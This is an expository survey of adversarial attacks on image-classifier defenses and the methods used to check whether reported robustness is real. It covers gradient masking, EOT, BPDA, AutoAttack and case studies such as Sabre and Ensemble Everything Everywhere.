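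Expectation over Transformation (EOT) sets the attacker a different goal, which is to raise the average loss over all the random choices t that the defense might make. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

In the coin example, the average over ten flips has the right sign 83% of the time. The attacker draws new samples at every step, so most of the remaining mistakes cancel out over a long search.

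Random resizing and padding, a defense with 12,528 combinations of size and position, illustrates the benefit of EOT's averaging. Its inventors had tried an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, and the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had got right before the attack. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. EOT samples only some combinations at each step, and the changes it finds tend to work on combinations it has not sampled. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set. With EOT, they cut accuracy to 0.0% and produced the chosen wrong label for every image, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

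That strict count matters because a randomized model may classify the same image differently each time. *Stochastic Security (2020)* proposes judging the model by its average output over the random choices instead. Attackers and defenders typically estimate this average from 10 to 30 draws, and the paper argues that an attacker must use enough draws to estimate it accurately before claiming success.

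Stochastic activation pruning randomizes the network instead of the image. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) applies it to a trained network. In each run, the defense sets some intermediate values to zero at random, with odds that depend on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. The paper tested it only against single-step attacks computed from a single random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradients from ten draws at each one. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because the defense divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

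*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) later corrected this result. It reports that the 2018 study had rebuilt the defense incorrectly, in a way that weakened it, and that the 2018 attack is not effective against the correct version. A new attack using BPDA reduced the correct version's accuracy to 0.1%, so the defense was still broken. The erratum also warns that BPDA can make an attack less effective. Athalye and colleagues had said in their conference talk that they might have got something wrong, and had pointed to their public code.

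Some of the input transformations needed both techniques. The inventors of this defense tried five ways of altering a photograph before classifying it, and the best of them kept more than 60% accuracy under their strongest attack. They had not managed a white-box attack, and they thought the attacker's ignorance of the random choices was particularly important. The transformations fell as follows:

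| Transformation | Why the gradient fails | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Random | EOT |
| Reducing the number of brightness levels | No useful slope | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | No useful slope | BPDA with the identity |
| Dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly | Both | EOT and BPDA |
| Quilting: rebuilding the image from patches of clean images | Both | EOT and BPDA |

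Accuracy dropped to 0% for the strongest of these defenses, and every attack produced the attacker's chosen label. The size of the change to the input is less clear, because the paper's results table gives 0.005 while the text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05.

### Attacking through a long chain of computations

PixelDefend, like Defense-GAN, rebuilds each image through a long chain of computations before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an attack on the whole model because the gradients vanish and require a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the chain. Because the rebuilt image stays close to the input, an attacker can estimate how one changes with the other without computing the gradient of each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9%, though they tested a newer version of PixelDefend's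 generative model, for which trained weights were available. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

Reparameterization is another way around the chain. The attacker looks for images that the rebuilding step would leave alone, and searches only among those. Formally, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function chosen so that

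g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The model's output f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)). This no longer includes the long computation g, so the attacker can follow the gradient with respect to z.

In a two-pixel example, g might run a thousand-step loop to find the nearest image whose pixels are equal, turning (0.50, 0.54) into (0.52, 0.52). The attacker sets h(z) = (z, z). Because the pixels of h(z) are already equal, g returns it unchanged, and the attacker needs only the slope of the classifier as z varies. If each pixel may change by at most 0.04, z can range from 0.50 to 0.54. This search misses some possibilities, because g turns the allowed image (0.54, 0.58) into (0.56, 0.56), which is outside the range of z. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that the defense works, but a successful one is a valid attack as long as g leaves the image unchanged.

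That proviso did not hold for Defense-GAN. The defense uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other so that one of them, the generator G, learns to turn lists of random numbers into realistic images. Given an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the list z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead. *Defense-GAN* (2018) reports that the defense was effective against most of the commonly considered attacks. In the inventors' white-box test, an attack with no limit on the size of the change caused errors on under 5% of images for the strongest model and 30% for the weakest. Any classifier should fail when changes are unlimited, so these low error rates suggested a problem with the attack.

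Here the natural choice for h is the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues searched for a z whose image was both close to the original and misclassified:

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The constant c sets the weight the search gives to fooling the classifier, and ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong. After 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, the attack succeeded every time. The average change was 0.0027 on the table's scale, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier without the defense.

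But these images did not fool Defense-GAN as built. A perfect search for the nearest generated image would have returned each of them unchanged. The real search uses gradient descent from several random starting points and doesn't reach the best answer, so it changed the images slightly, and the classifier often classified them correctly. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA to attack the defense with its real search. This attack worked on only 45% of the images, leaving an accuracy of 55%, with changes of up to 0.0051.

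In their conference talk they set Defense-GAN as a challenge for others, and a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) met it. The new attack also searches over z, but it adds random noise to the generated image and maximizes the average error over many draws of the noise, as in EOT. It therefore favors images that remain misclassified after small changes like those caused by Defense-GAN's imperfect search. Accuracy fell to 3% with the same limit and settings as in 2018, and to 5% with the settings recommended by Defense-GAN's inventors, who had claimed 96%.

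### Fooling a detector without a gradient

Local intrinsic dimensionality, an unusual case among the nine, is a statistic that describes how the data fill the space around an input, based on the distances between that input and its nearest neighbors. Its proponents found larger values for adversarial examples than for ordinary images and trained a detector on the difference. They told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense, but their paper argued that the detector was hard to evade. As evidence, the paper reported that a standard attack modified to penalize high values never succeeded.

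Athalye and colleagues attributed that failure to changes in the image's nearest neighbors. The gradient shows how to change the image's distance from its current nearest neighbors, but as the image moves, other images become the nearest. The gradient therefore exists but points the wrong way for the search as a whole.

Athalye and colleagues needed none of the three techniques here. They ignored the detector and attacked the classifier, searching for images it would mislabel with high confidence. (Carlini and Wagner had done something similar when they raised κ to make adversarial examples transfer.) At a perturbation limit of 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The main table reports 5% accuracy at a limit of 0.031. A looser limit can only help an attacker, so the higher accuracy must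 be due to a less effective attack, not a more robust model.

### Attackers who know less

All of these attacks assume white-box access, and some of the defenses may do better against an attacker who knows less. The inventors of the quilting transformation told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger if the attacker didn't fully know how the quilting was done. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) cites a finding that randomized defenses work against black-box and gray-box attackers but fail against white-box ones. The successes in that finding are failed attacks, and a stronger attack might still work. The finding also doesn't support the 2018 claims, because all nine papers claimed white-box robustness.

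Athalye and colleagues accept that a developer may keep some things secret, such as the weights, but they think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method, and submit inputs to the model. They reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if the attack succeeds on both.

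### The defenses that survived

Adversarial training was the only approach whose claimed robustness the new attacks could not reduce. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031, close to the figure Mądry and colleagues had reported. The original evaluation had included all the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

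Cascade adversarial training held up under attack, but with much lower accuracy. The developer trains one network, runs a multi-step attack on it, and then trains a second network on the resulting images and on others from a one-step attack. The paper claimed only 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps more than 70%. Athalye and colleagues credit the inventors with running a strong attack themselves, which is why the claim was modest and held up.

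The 47% is still an upper bound, and it covers only small changes to each pixel. Athalye and colleagues note that training on these changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways, and that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet. In their talk, they listed adversarial training alongside Defense-GAN as a challenge and said they had not been able to break it at all.

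## Which signs show that an attack is failing?

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack failed because its search broke down, and not because the model withstood it. All of them rest on one fact: an attacker who gains options can ignore them, so the best attack open to a stronger attacker is at least as good as the best one open to a weaker attacker. If every change in a set A also belongs to a set B, then

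max over δ in A of L(f(x + δ), y) ≤ max over δ in B of L(f(x + δ), y)

Real attacks can only underestimate these maxima. If an attack restricted to A reaches a higher loss than an attack that can search all of B, the attack on B must have missed the maximum over B.

### The five signs

| Sign | Why a working search would not produce it |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones | An iterative attacker can start from the one-step result and keep it if nothing better turns up |
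| Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack |
| Attacks with no limit on the change do not reach 100% success | The attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | The attacker could have tried the same points, and a useful gradient should beat guessing |
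| A larger limit on the change does not raise the success rate | Every change allowed under the old limit is still allowed |

The last sign doesn't follow from the inequality alone, which implies only that success can't fall as the limit increases. Success could stay level over a small increase, but it must eventually reach 100%, so a curve that stays flat over a wide range is suspicious.

The rounded pixel from earlier shows four of the signs. Ordinary PGD leaves the pixel at 0.52 whether the limit is 0.04, 0.4 or there is no limit. Random sampling and an attack through a substitute model both find the error that PGD misses. Only the comparison of one-step and iterative attacks looks normal, because FGSM doesn't move the pixel either.

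Thermometer encoding and Defense-GAN had both shown such signs in their inventors' own tests. Comparing black-box with white-box attacks became the usual test. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that high accuracy under white-box attack and low accuracy under black-box attack strongly suggest obfuscation, while high white-box and fair black-box accuracy suggest a mixture of obfuscation and real robustness.

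If a one-step attack, a black-box attack or random sampling succeeds where the main attack failed, the reported robust accuracy is too high, because it has found actual adversarial examples. An attack's failure with no size limit, or a flat curve, proves only that the search is poor. For example, the model with the rounded pixel is robust when the pixel starts at 0.50 and the limit is 0.04, yet PGD still finds nothing when the limit is removed. None of the signs identifies the cause, which may be masking, a badly chosen step size or a bug.

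### Why passing all five proves little

An attack can miss many adversarial examples without showing any of the five signs, because the signs appear only when the search is poor enough to reverse the expected order of two results. Suppose that 50 of 100 images have adversarial examples within the limit. A one-step attack breaks 15 of them, a transfer attack 10, random sampling none and PGD 30. Under a looser limit PGD breaks 60 of the 100 images, and with no limit it breaks them all. None of the signs appears, but PGD has missed 20 of the 50 vulnerable images, so the reported robust accuracy is 70% instead of 50%.

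Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that some researchers nonetheless began to treat a clean result as proof that a defense did not mask gradients, and cites eight papers that did so. Its counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights or intermediate values and learns during training how much to add. The defense's inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

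Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise, then attacked them using ten steps of PGD and five restarts. They repeated the attack with EOT, averaging each gradient over 25 draws of the noise for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S, a transformer network. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet images at a perturbation limit of 4/255, for noise added to the weights. ResNet-50 classified images using 100 labels, while DeiT-S used 1,000.

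| Network | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 50.94% | Not needed |
| ResNet-50, one noise setting per layer | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| ResNet-50, one noise setting per channel | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| ResNet-50, one noise setting per weight | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 27.24% | Not needed |
| DeiT-S, one noise setting per layer | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The noise seemed to add about ten percentage points to ResNet-50's accuracy under plain PGD. Under EOT, every noisy network did worse than the same network without noise, although the difference was small for DeiT-S.

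The five signs miss this kind of masking because noise weakens a gradient attack without stopping it. Noisy gradients still point roughly the right way on average, so extra steps still help. On the ResNet-50 with one noise setting per layer, accuracy was 71.24% under FGSM and 60.60% under PGD, so the iterative attack was stronger than the single-step one, as expected.

The counterexample has a gap because Popovic and colleagues took the clean result on the five signs from the defense's original paper and do not report repeating those checks on their own ImageNet networks. Their main point does not depend on this one defense, though, because it follows from the logic of the signs. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the list and concede that even the longer list may miss some cases.

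### The 2019 evaluation advice

Carlini and colleagues drew on the experience of 2018 to write a much longer checklist. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in some evaluation that later failed, but they call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defenses to satisfy all of them, and they note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defenses known, does not satisfy them all.

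One check is to double the number of steps and confirm that the attack's success rate doesn't rise. This catches an attack that stopped too early, but not one that is stuck. For example, PGD on the rounded pixel passes this check because the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so extra steps don't move the pixel.

Another item is to combine attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose two attacks each break 30 of 100 images, with no overlap. Reporting either attack alone gives 70% accuracy, but only 40% of the images survive both. Comparing attacks image by image also makes the second of the five signs more sensitive, because a gradient attack might break more images overall while a black-box attack breaks many that it missed. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images when the gradient is sound.

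They advise running at least one attack that uses no gradient and at least one that uses only the model's predicted label. Many gradient-free attacks still rely on the model's confidence scores, so a defense that flattens those scores can block them too. Randomized models also defeated the gradient-free attacks of the time. A transfer attack needs a substitute model as similar to the defended model as possible, and examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. Running several near-copies of one attack adds little, and testing with the same attack used in training can overstate robustness, as FGSM training showed.

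The checklist also includes releasing code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them.

An evaluator can also test the attack directly by running it on a model known to be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues suggest building a broken model and confirming that the attack breaks it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) develops this idea into an "active test", in contrast to passive checks for odd results. The evaluator alters the defended model so that adversarial examples are sure to exist, then runs the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak.

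In the single-pixel example, PGD found no error on the retrained network because the errors begin at 0.58 and the permitted range ends at 0.56. To test the search, the evaluator plants an error within the range by moving the start of the errors down to 0.55, and PGD climbs to 0.55 and finds it. With the rounding step in place, PGD stays at 0.52 although an error is certain to exist at 0.56, so its earlier failures to find an error are not evidence of robustness. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, since the planted error may be easier to find than a natural one.

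### AutoAttack

The 2019 advice depends on the evaluator's skill and effort. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without choosing settings, and they called their fixed set of four attacks AutoAttack. Each attack covers a weakness in the others:

| Attack | How it searches | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | PGD that reduces its own step size when progress stalls | A badly chosen step size |
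| Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio | The same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits | A saturated softmax |
| FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | Looks for the smallest change that alters the label | Dependence on a particular loss |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help | Useless gradients |

The difference of logits ratio answers the problem that defensive distillation exposed. In its untargeted form, the loss is

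DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the correct label's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the correct label has a logit of 5 and the next two have 0 and −1. The loss is −5/6. If distillation multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss is −500/600, which is the same number, and its gradient with respect to the image is unchanged, whereas cross-entropy would saturate.

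AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, in line with the 2019 advice. It also has a check for gradient masking. If Square Attack breaks many images that the three gradient attacks missed, the gradients are suspect.

A fixed set of attacks is still not an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues had already warned that running the best existing attacks with default settings is not enough to test a new defense, because researchers tuned those attacks on older defenses. If a classifier rounds its input first, the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack get no usable gradient. The test then depends entirely on Square Attack, whereas an attacker who knew about the rounding would use BPDA.

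AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Using the same test for every model removes one source of inflated claims, because developers no longer choose the attacks that determine their rank. But each score is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could lower some scores more than others and change the ranking.

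### Checking a kernel machine

Two papers from 2026 apply these checks to unfamiliar kinds of model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify an input by measuring its similarity to each training example, using a function called a kernel, and adding up weighted votes. These kernel machines kept more accuracy under attack than ordinarily trained neural networks, in some cases by 40 percentage points.

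To check for masking, Yadav and colleagues compared PGD with SPSA (Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation), a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss from its values at pairs of nearby points. They reasoned that if SPSA is the weaker attack, the gradients are sound. SPSA was weaker on every model except those that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features, which are thousands of randomly drawn waves. Models that approximate the Gaussian kernel in the same way showed no masking. The table gives accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

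| Model | Images | Limit | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Laplacian kernel (ridge regression) | KMNIST | 8/255 | 86.67% | 89.73% |
| Exact Laplacian kernel (ridge regression) | KMNIST | 40/255 | 13.52% | 61.42% |
| Gaussian random features | Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| Laplacian random features | KMNIST | 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| Laplacian random features | KMNIST | 40/255 | 71.15% | 8.07% |

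For the exception, SPSA found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for more than half the test images at 8/255, so the PGD figure is far too high. Yadav and colleagues advise against taking the PGD figures for this model at face value. They trace the problem to the waves' frequencies, a few of which are extremely high for the Laplacian kernel. Such waves can dominate the slope at a point while revealing little about the loss a short distance away.

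The clean results support much less, because SPSA was a crude attack here. It used 16 random directions for each estimate, or 32 for one type of kernel machine, on images with 784 pixels. For m random directions and n pixels, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

√( m / (m + n − 1) )

The cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is 0.14 with 16 directions and 0.20 with 32, where 1 would be a perfect match. Each estimate is therefore mostly noise, though the errors partly cancel over many steps. PGD should easily beat an attack that relies on these estimates. On the exact Laplacian kernel at 40/255, it won by 48 percentage points. Masking could have removed most of that lead without changing which attack came out ahead, so the comparison rules out only severe masking.

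The PGD results themselves are better evidence for the exact kernel. Accuracy fell steadily to 13.52% as the limit grew, so the attack was finding adversarial examples by following the gradient. The random-feature model kept 59.37% accuracy even at 55/255, which should have raised suspicion even without SPSA.

Modest masking would still matter for the paper's main comparison. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, the exact Laplacian kernel kept 66.33% accuracy under PGD, while LeNet, a small neural network, kept 26.88%. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the gap shows that the kernel machine is more robust only if PGD overestimates robustness by about the same amount on both models. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tuned these attacks for neural networks, but they expect the attacks to work well on kernel machines, whose loss should be smooth. They used only one attack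 from AutoAttack, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, and the full suite would have been a stronger check.

### Checking a spiking detector

In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking neural network that draws labeled boxes around objects in a picture. The units of a spiking network accumulate a charge and fire when it passes a threshold. A threshold has no useful slope, so developers train these networks by substituting a smooth function for it, much as BPDA does.

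Ten steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255 cut the detector's accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, but 71% of the boxes remained, nearly all of them wrong. On other detectors, the same attack removed most of the boxes. A stronger search, Auto-PGD with 100 steps, lowered accuracy slightly less. Kang and Baek recognized that this resembles obfuscated gradients but argued against that explanation, mainly because transfer attacks were "inert" while white-box attacks worked.

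Their argument shows that one of the five signs is absent. It would be stronger evidence if the transfer attack had been likely to succeed. Examples made on EMS-YOLO also failed on the other models, which suggests that these detectors share few adversarial examples. If so, a transfer attack would fail with or without masking. The measure behind the word "inert" also reflects harm poorly. It subtracts the percentage of boxes removed from the percentage of accuracy lost. Kang and Baek report values of −13 or lower for attacks transferred to EMS-YOLO, but white-box PGD at 2/255 scored −16.3 while removing 59.1% of the accuracy.

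The success of PGD is stronger evidence, since useless gradients could not have led it to images that destroy 92% of the accuracy. But the white-box results also contain a warning sign:

| White-box attack on EMS-YOLO | Limit | Boxes removed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
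| Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

The attack is designed to lower the detector's total confidence in its boxes, so the share of boxes removed roughly measures its success. That share fell from 75.4% to 29.0% as the limit grew, even though every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. This drop is a stronger form of the fifth sign than a flat curve. The longer search removed 89.0%, which suggests that ten steps were too few at the largest limit.

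The five signs apply only to the quantity that an attack is trying to change. Neither attack was trying to maximize accuracy lost, so its small drop from 92.0% to 89.4% is not a sign of a faulty search. A better search for one goal can do slightly worse on another.

Kang and Baek's basic finding stands, because a failure an attack produces is real even if the search was poor. Their claim that the surviving boxes reflect the detector's design rather than an unfinished search is less secure. The gap between accuracy lost and boxes removed shrank from 63.0 points to 5.6 with 100 steps of ordinary PGD, and to 0.4 with Auto-PGD. They leave query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work.

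## Why did defenses keep failing after 2018?

Researchers tested defenses more carefully after 2018, but the defenses kept failing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no defenses in 2017 had been tested against an adaptive attack, one built with knowledge of how the defense works. The share rose to about a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defenses recently accepted at leading conferences, keeping only one where several shared the same idea. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to substantially below what had been claimed, and most of the defenses added no robustness. The teams behind twelve defenses confirmed the results, and the thirteenth team did not reply.

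The 2018 attacks required new techniques such as BPDA and EOT. By 2020 the tools were all well known, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the remaining problem was how people used them.

### An activation function that hides the gradient

K-winners-take-all hid its gradients on purpose, while most of the defenses described so far did so by accident. It changes the activation function, the operation each layer of a network applies to its values before passing them on. It keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, k was a tenth of the number of values in the layer.

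Suppose a layer produces the values 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and the defense keeps only the largest and sets the others to zero. The next layer receives (0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image turns the first two values into 0.49 and 0.50, the next layer receives (0, 0.50, 0). A score equal to four times the first value received minus four times the second then jumps from 2 to −2. The gradient before the jump describes only how the score varies with the first value, so it doesn't show that the jump is near.

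The inventors reported CIFAR-10 accuracy of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, under attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and a transfer attack from a separately trained copy, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks of the same design can differ greatly internally when trained from different starting weights. In their experience, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy or lower.

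They broke the defense in three stages:

1. They ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.
2. They plotted the loss along a random direction, changing the input by at most 0.1%. It stayed roughly flat, jumped, and then stayed flat again. The gradient was accurate on each flat stretch but said nothing about the jumps.
3. They estimated the slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes of about the size the threat model allows, and took 100 steps with these estimates.

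Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without k-winners-take-all would have done much better.

A wider estimate works because it can compare the loss at distant points. If the loss is usually higher after adding a random change δ than after subtracting it, the attacker should move in the direction of δ. Tramèr and colleagues describe this method, which needs no gradient from the model, but their printed formula averages the model's gradients at the random points, which would leave out the jumps in the loss.

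### Unstable arithmetic

Another of the thirteen defenses hid its gradient by accident. It was based on error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some digits have flipped. The defense gives each label a string of ones and zeros, trains a separate classifier to predict each digit, and chooses the label whose string is closest to the predictions. An attacker has to flip several digits at once, and the inventors hoped a change that fooled one classifier would not fool the others.

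One defense reportedly kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn almost any picture gray. Its inventors cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues took it as evidence of gradient masking, because accuracy should have fallen much further.

They found a likely cause in the code. It passed each classifier's raw score through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then took a logarithm, applied the softmax and took another logarithm to compute the loss. These steps can lose the gradient even when they barely change the answer, because a large score saturates the sigmoid just as large logits saturated the softmax in defensive distillation.

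Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's loss on the difference between scores, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then reduced it to below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, starting the attack five times for each label, and accepting any adversarial example found along the way.

### Sabre

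Four years later, the evaluation of a defense called Sabre used an attack that was meant to expose gradient masking but caused it instead. Sabre filters noise out of an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the Sabre paper in 2024. Sabre's inventors reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time at a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 29% against the previous best defense.

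In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found warning signs in the published results for the Sabre defense. Sabre kept about 93% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. One-step attacks also did more damage than 100 steps of PGD.

The inventors had used BPDA to attack a filter that already had a usable gradient. BPDA replaced that gradient with the slope of the identity function, which was a much poorer guide. Carlini changed one line of code to remove BPDA, and accuracy fell to 0%. The inventors then released three more versions, and he broke each of them:

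| Version | Why the attack failed | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a good gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a slope with the wrong sign | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% |
| Fourth | PGD steps raised accuracy, for unknown reasons | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

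The second version's rounding function was meant to have a useful slope, but the slope was negative almost everywhere. The chain rule multiplies by this slope, which reversed the gradient, so PGD moved away from adversarial examples. Carlini trained his own CIFAR-10 model for this version with the published code because the inventors had not yet supplied one.

Sabre's developers replied that they had used BPDA only to make the filter differentiable. They argued that accuracy could rise under attack because Sabre filters more heavily when it detects more noise. They had also taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and they left attacks designed against Sabre to future work. They said gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also run an attack that doesn't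 use them.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) presents a defense that makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and feeds them to one network. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each score the labels. A rule called CrossMax then combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, does the same for each label across the layers, and takes the third-highest result for each label. This prevents one or two overconfident layers from deciding the answer.

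*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the defense's claimed accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 as 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels. The defense also had some evidence in its favor besides these scores, since attacks on it produced changes that people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the target label was "cat". The original paper calls this a side effect of robustness, and earlier researchers had seen it in adversarially trained networks.

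Zhang and colleagues trained their own networks with the released code. A plot of the loss showed sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the random choices. The original attack also passed only 60% of the time in a test where every image was certain to have an adversarial example. They then built a stronger attack and tried it on 100 images from each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
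|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The copy without CrossMax took a plain average of the layers' scores. Gradient attacks worked poorly on CrossMax because each label's score depends on whichever layer ranks third, which can change as the image changes. The recognizable changes had also been misleading. Robust networks often produce them, but this network also produced them despite having little robustness.

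The attackers also made a serious mistake in an earlier version of their report, which put the defense's accuracy near zero. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the limit on changes from the image at the start of each round instead of from the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort, one of the defense's two inventors, found the error. The attackers corrected the report and thanked him. They now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program.

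Fort maintains that the defense has some robustness. With a stronger network, he measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stayed within the limit, and he called the figure preliminary. It is an upper bound for a different network, so it doesn't contradict the 13.6%. He also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images with a short list of labels, and they mostly chose the same wrong label as the model. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, some answers counted as errors may be reasonable, but two images are too few to estimate how many.

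### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification is harder to evaluate because attacking it takes so much computation. The defender adds random noise to the input to drown out any adversarial change. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise a little at a time, then rebuilds the image, and an ordinary classifier labels it. DiffPure, the best-known version, can take dozens of steps to rebuild an image.

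Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step, which can take more memory than a researcher has. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that, for this reason, most evaluations treated BPDA, which doesn't differentiate the purifier, as the strongest white-box attack. *ADBM* (2024) describes how to save memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others as needed. Its attack combines the resulting full gradient with many steps and many random draws, and the paper concludes that earlier tests of DiffPure were insufficient.

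The difficulty of computing gradients can also distort comparisons between purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers that add little noise, and so need few rebuilding steps, were vulnerable to its attack. It gives as a reason that their gradients are easier to compute. If so, longer purification may appear more robust partly because the attack against it is weaker.

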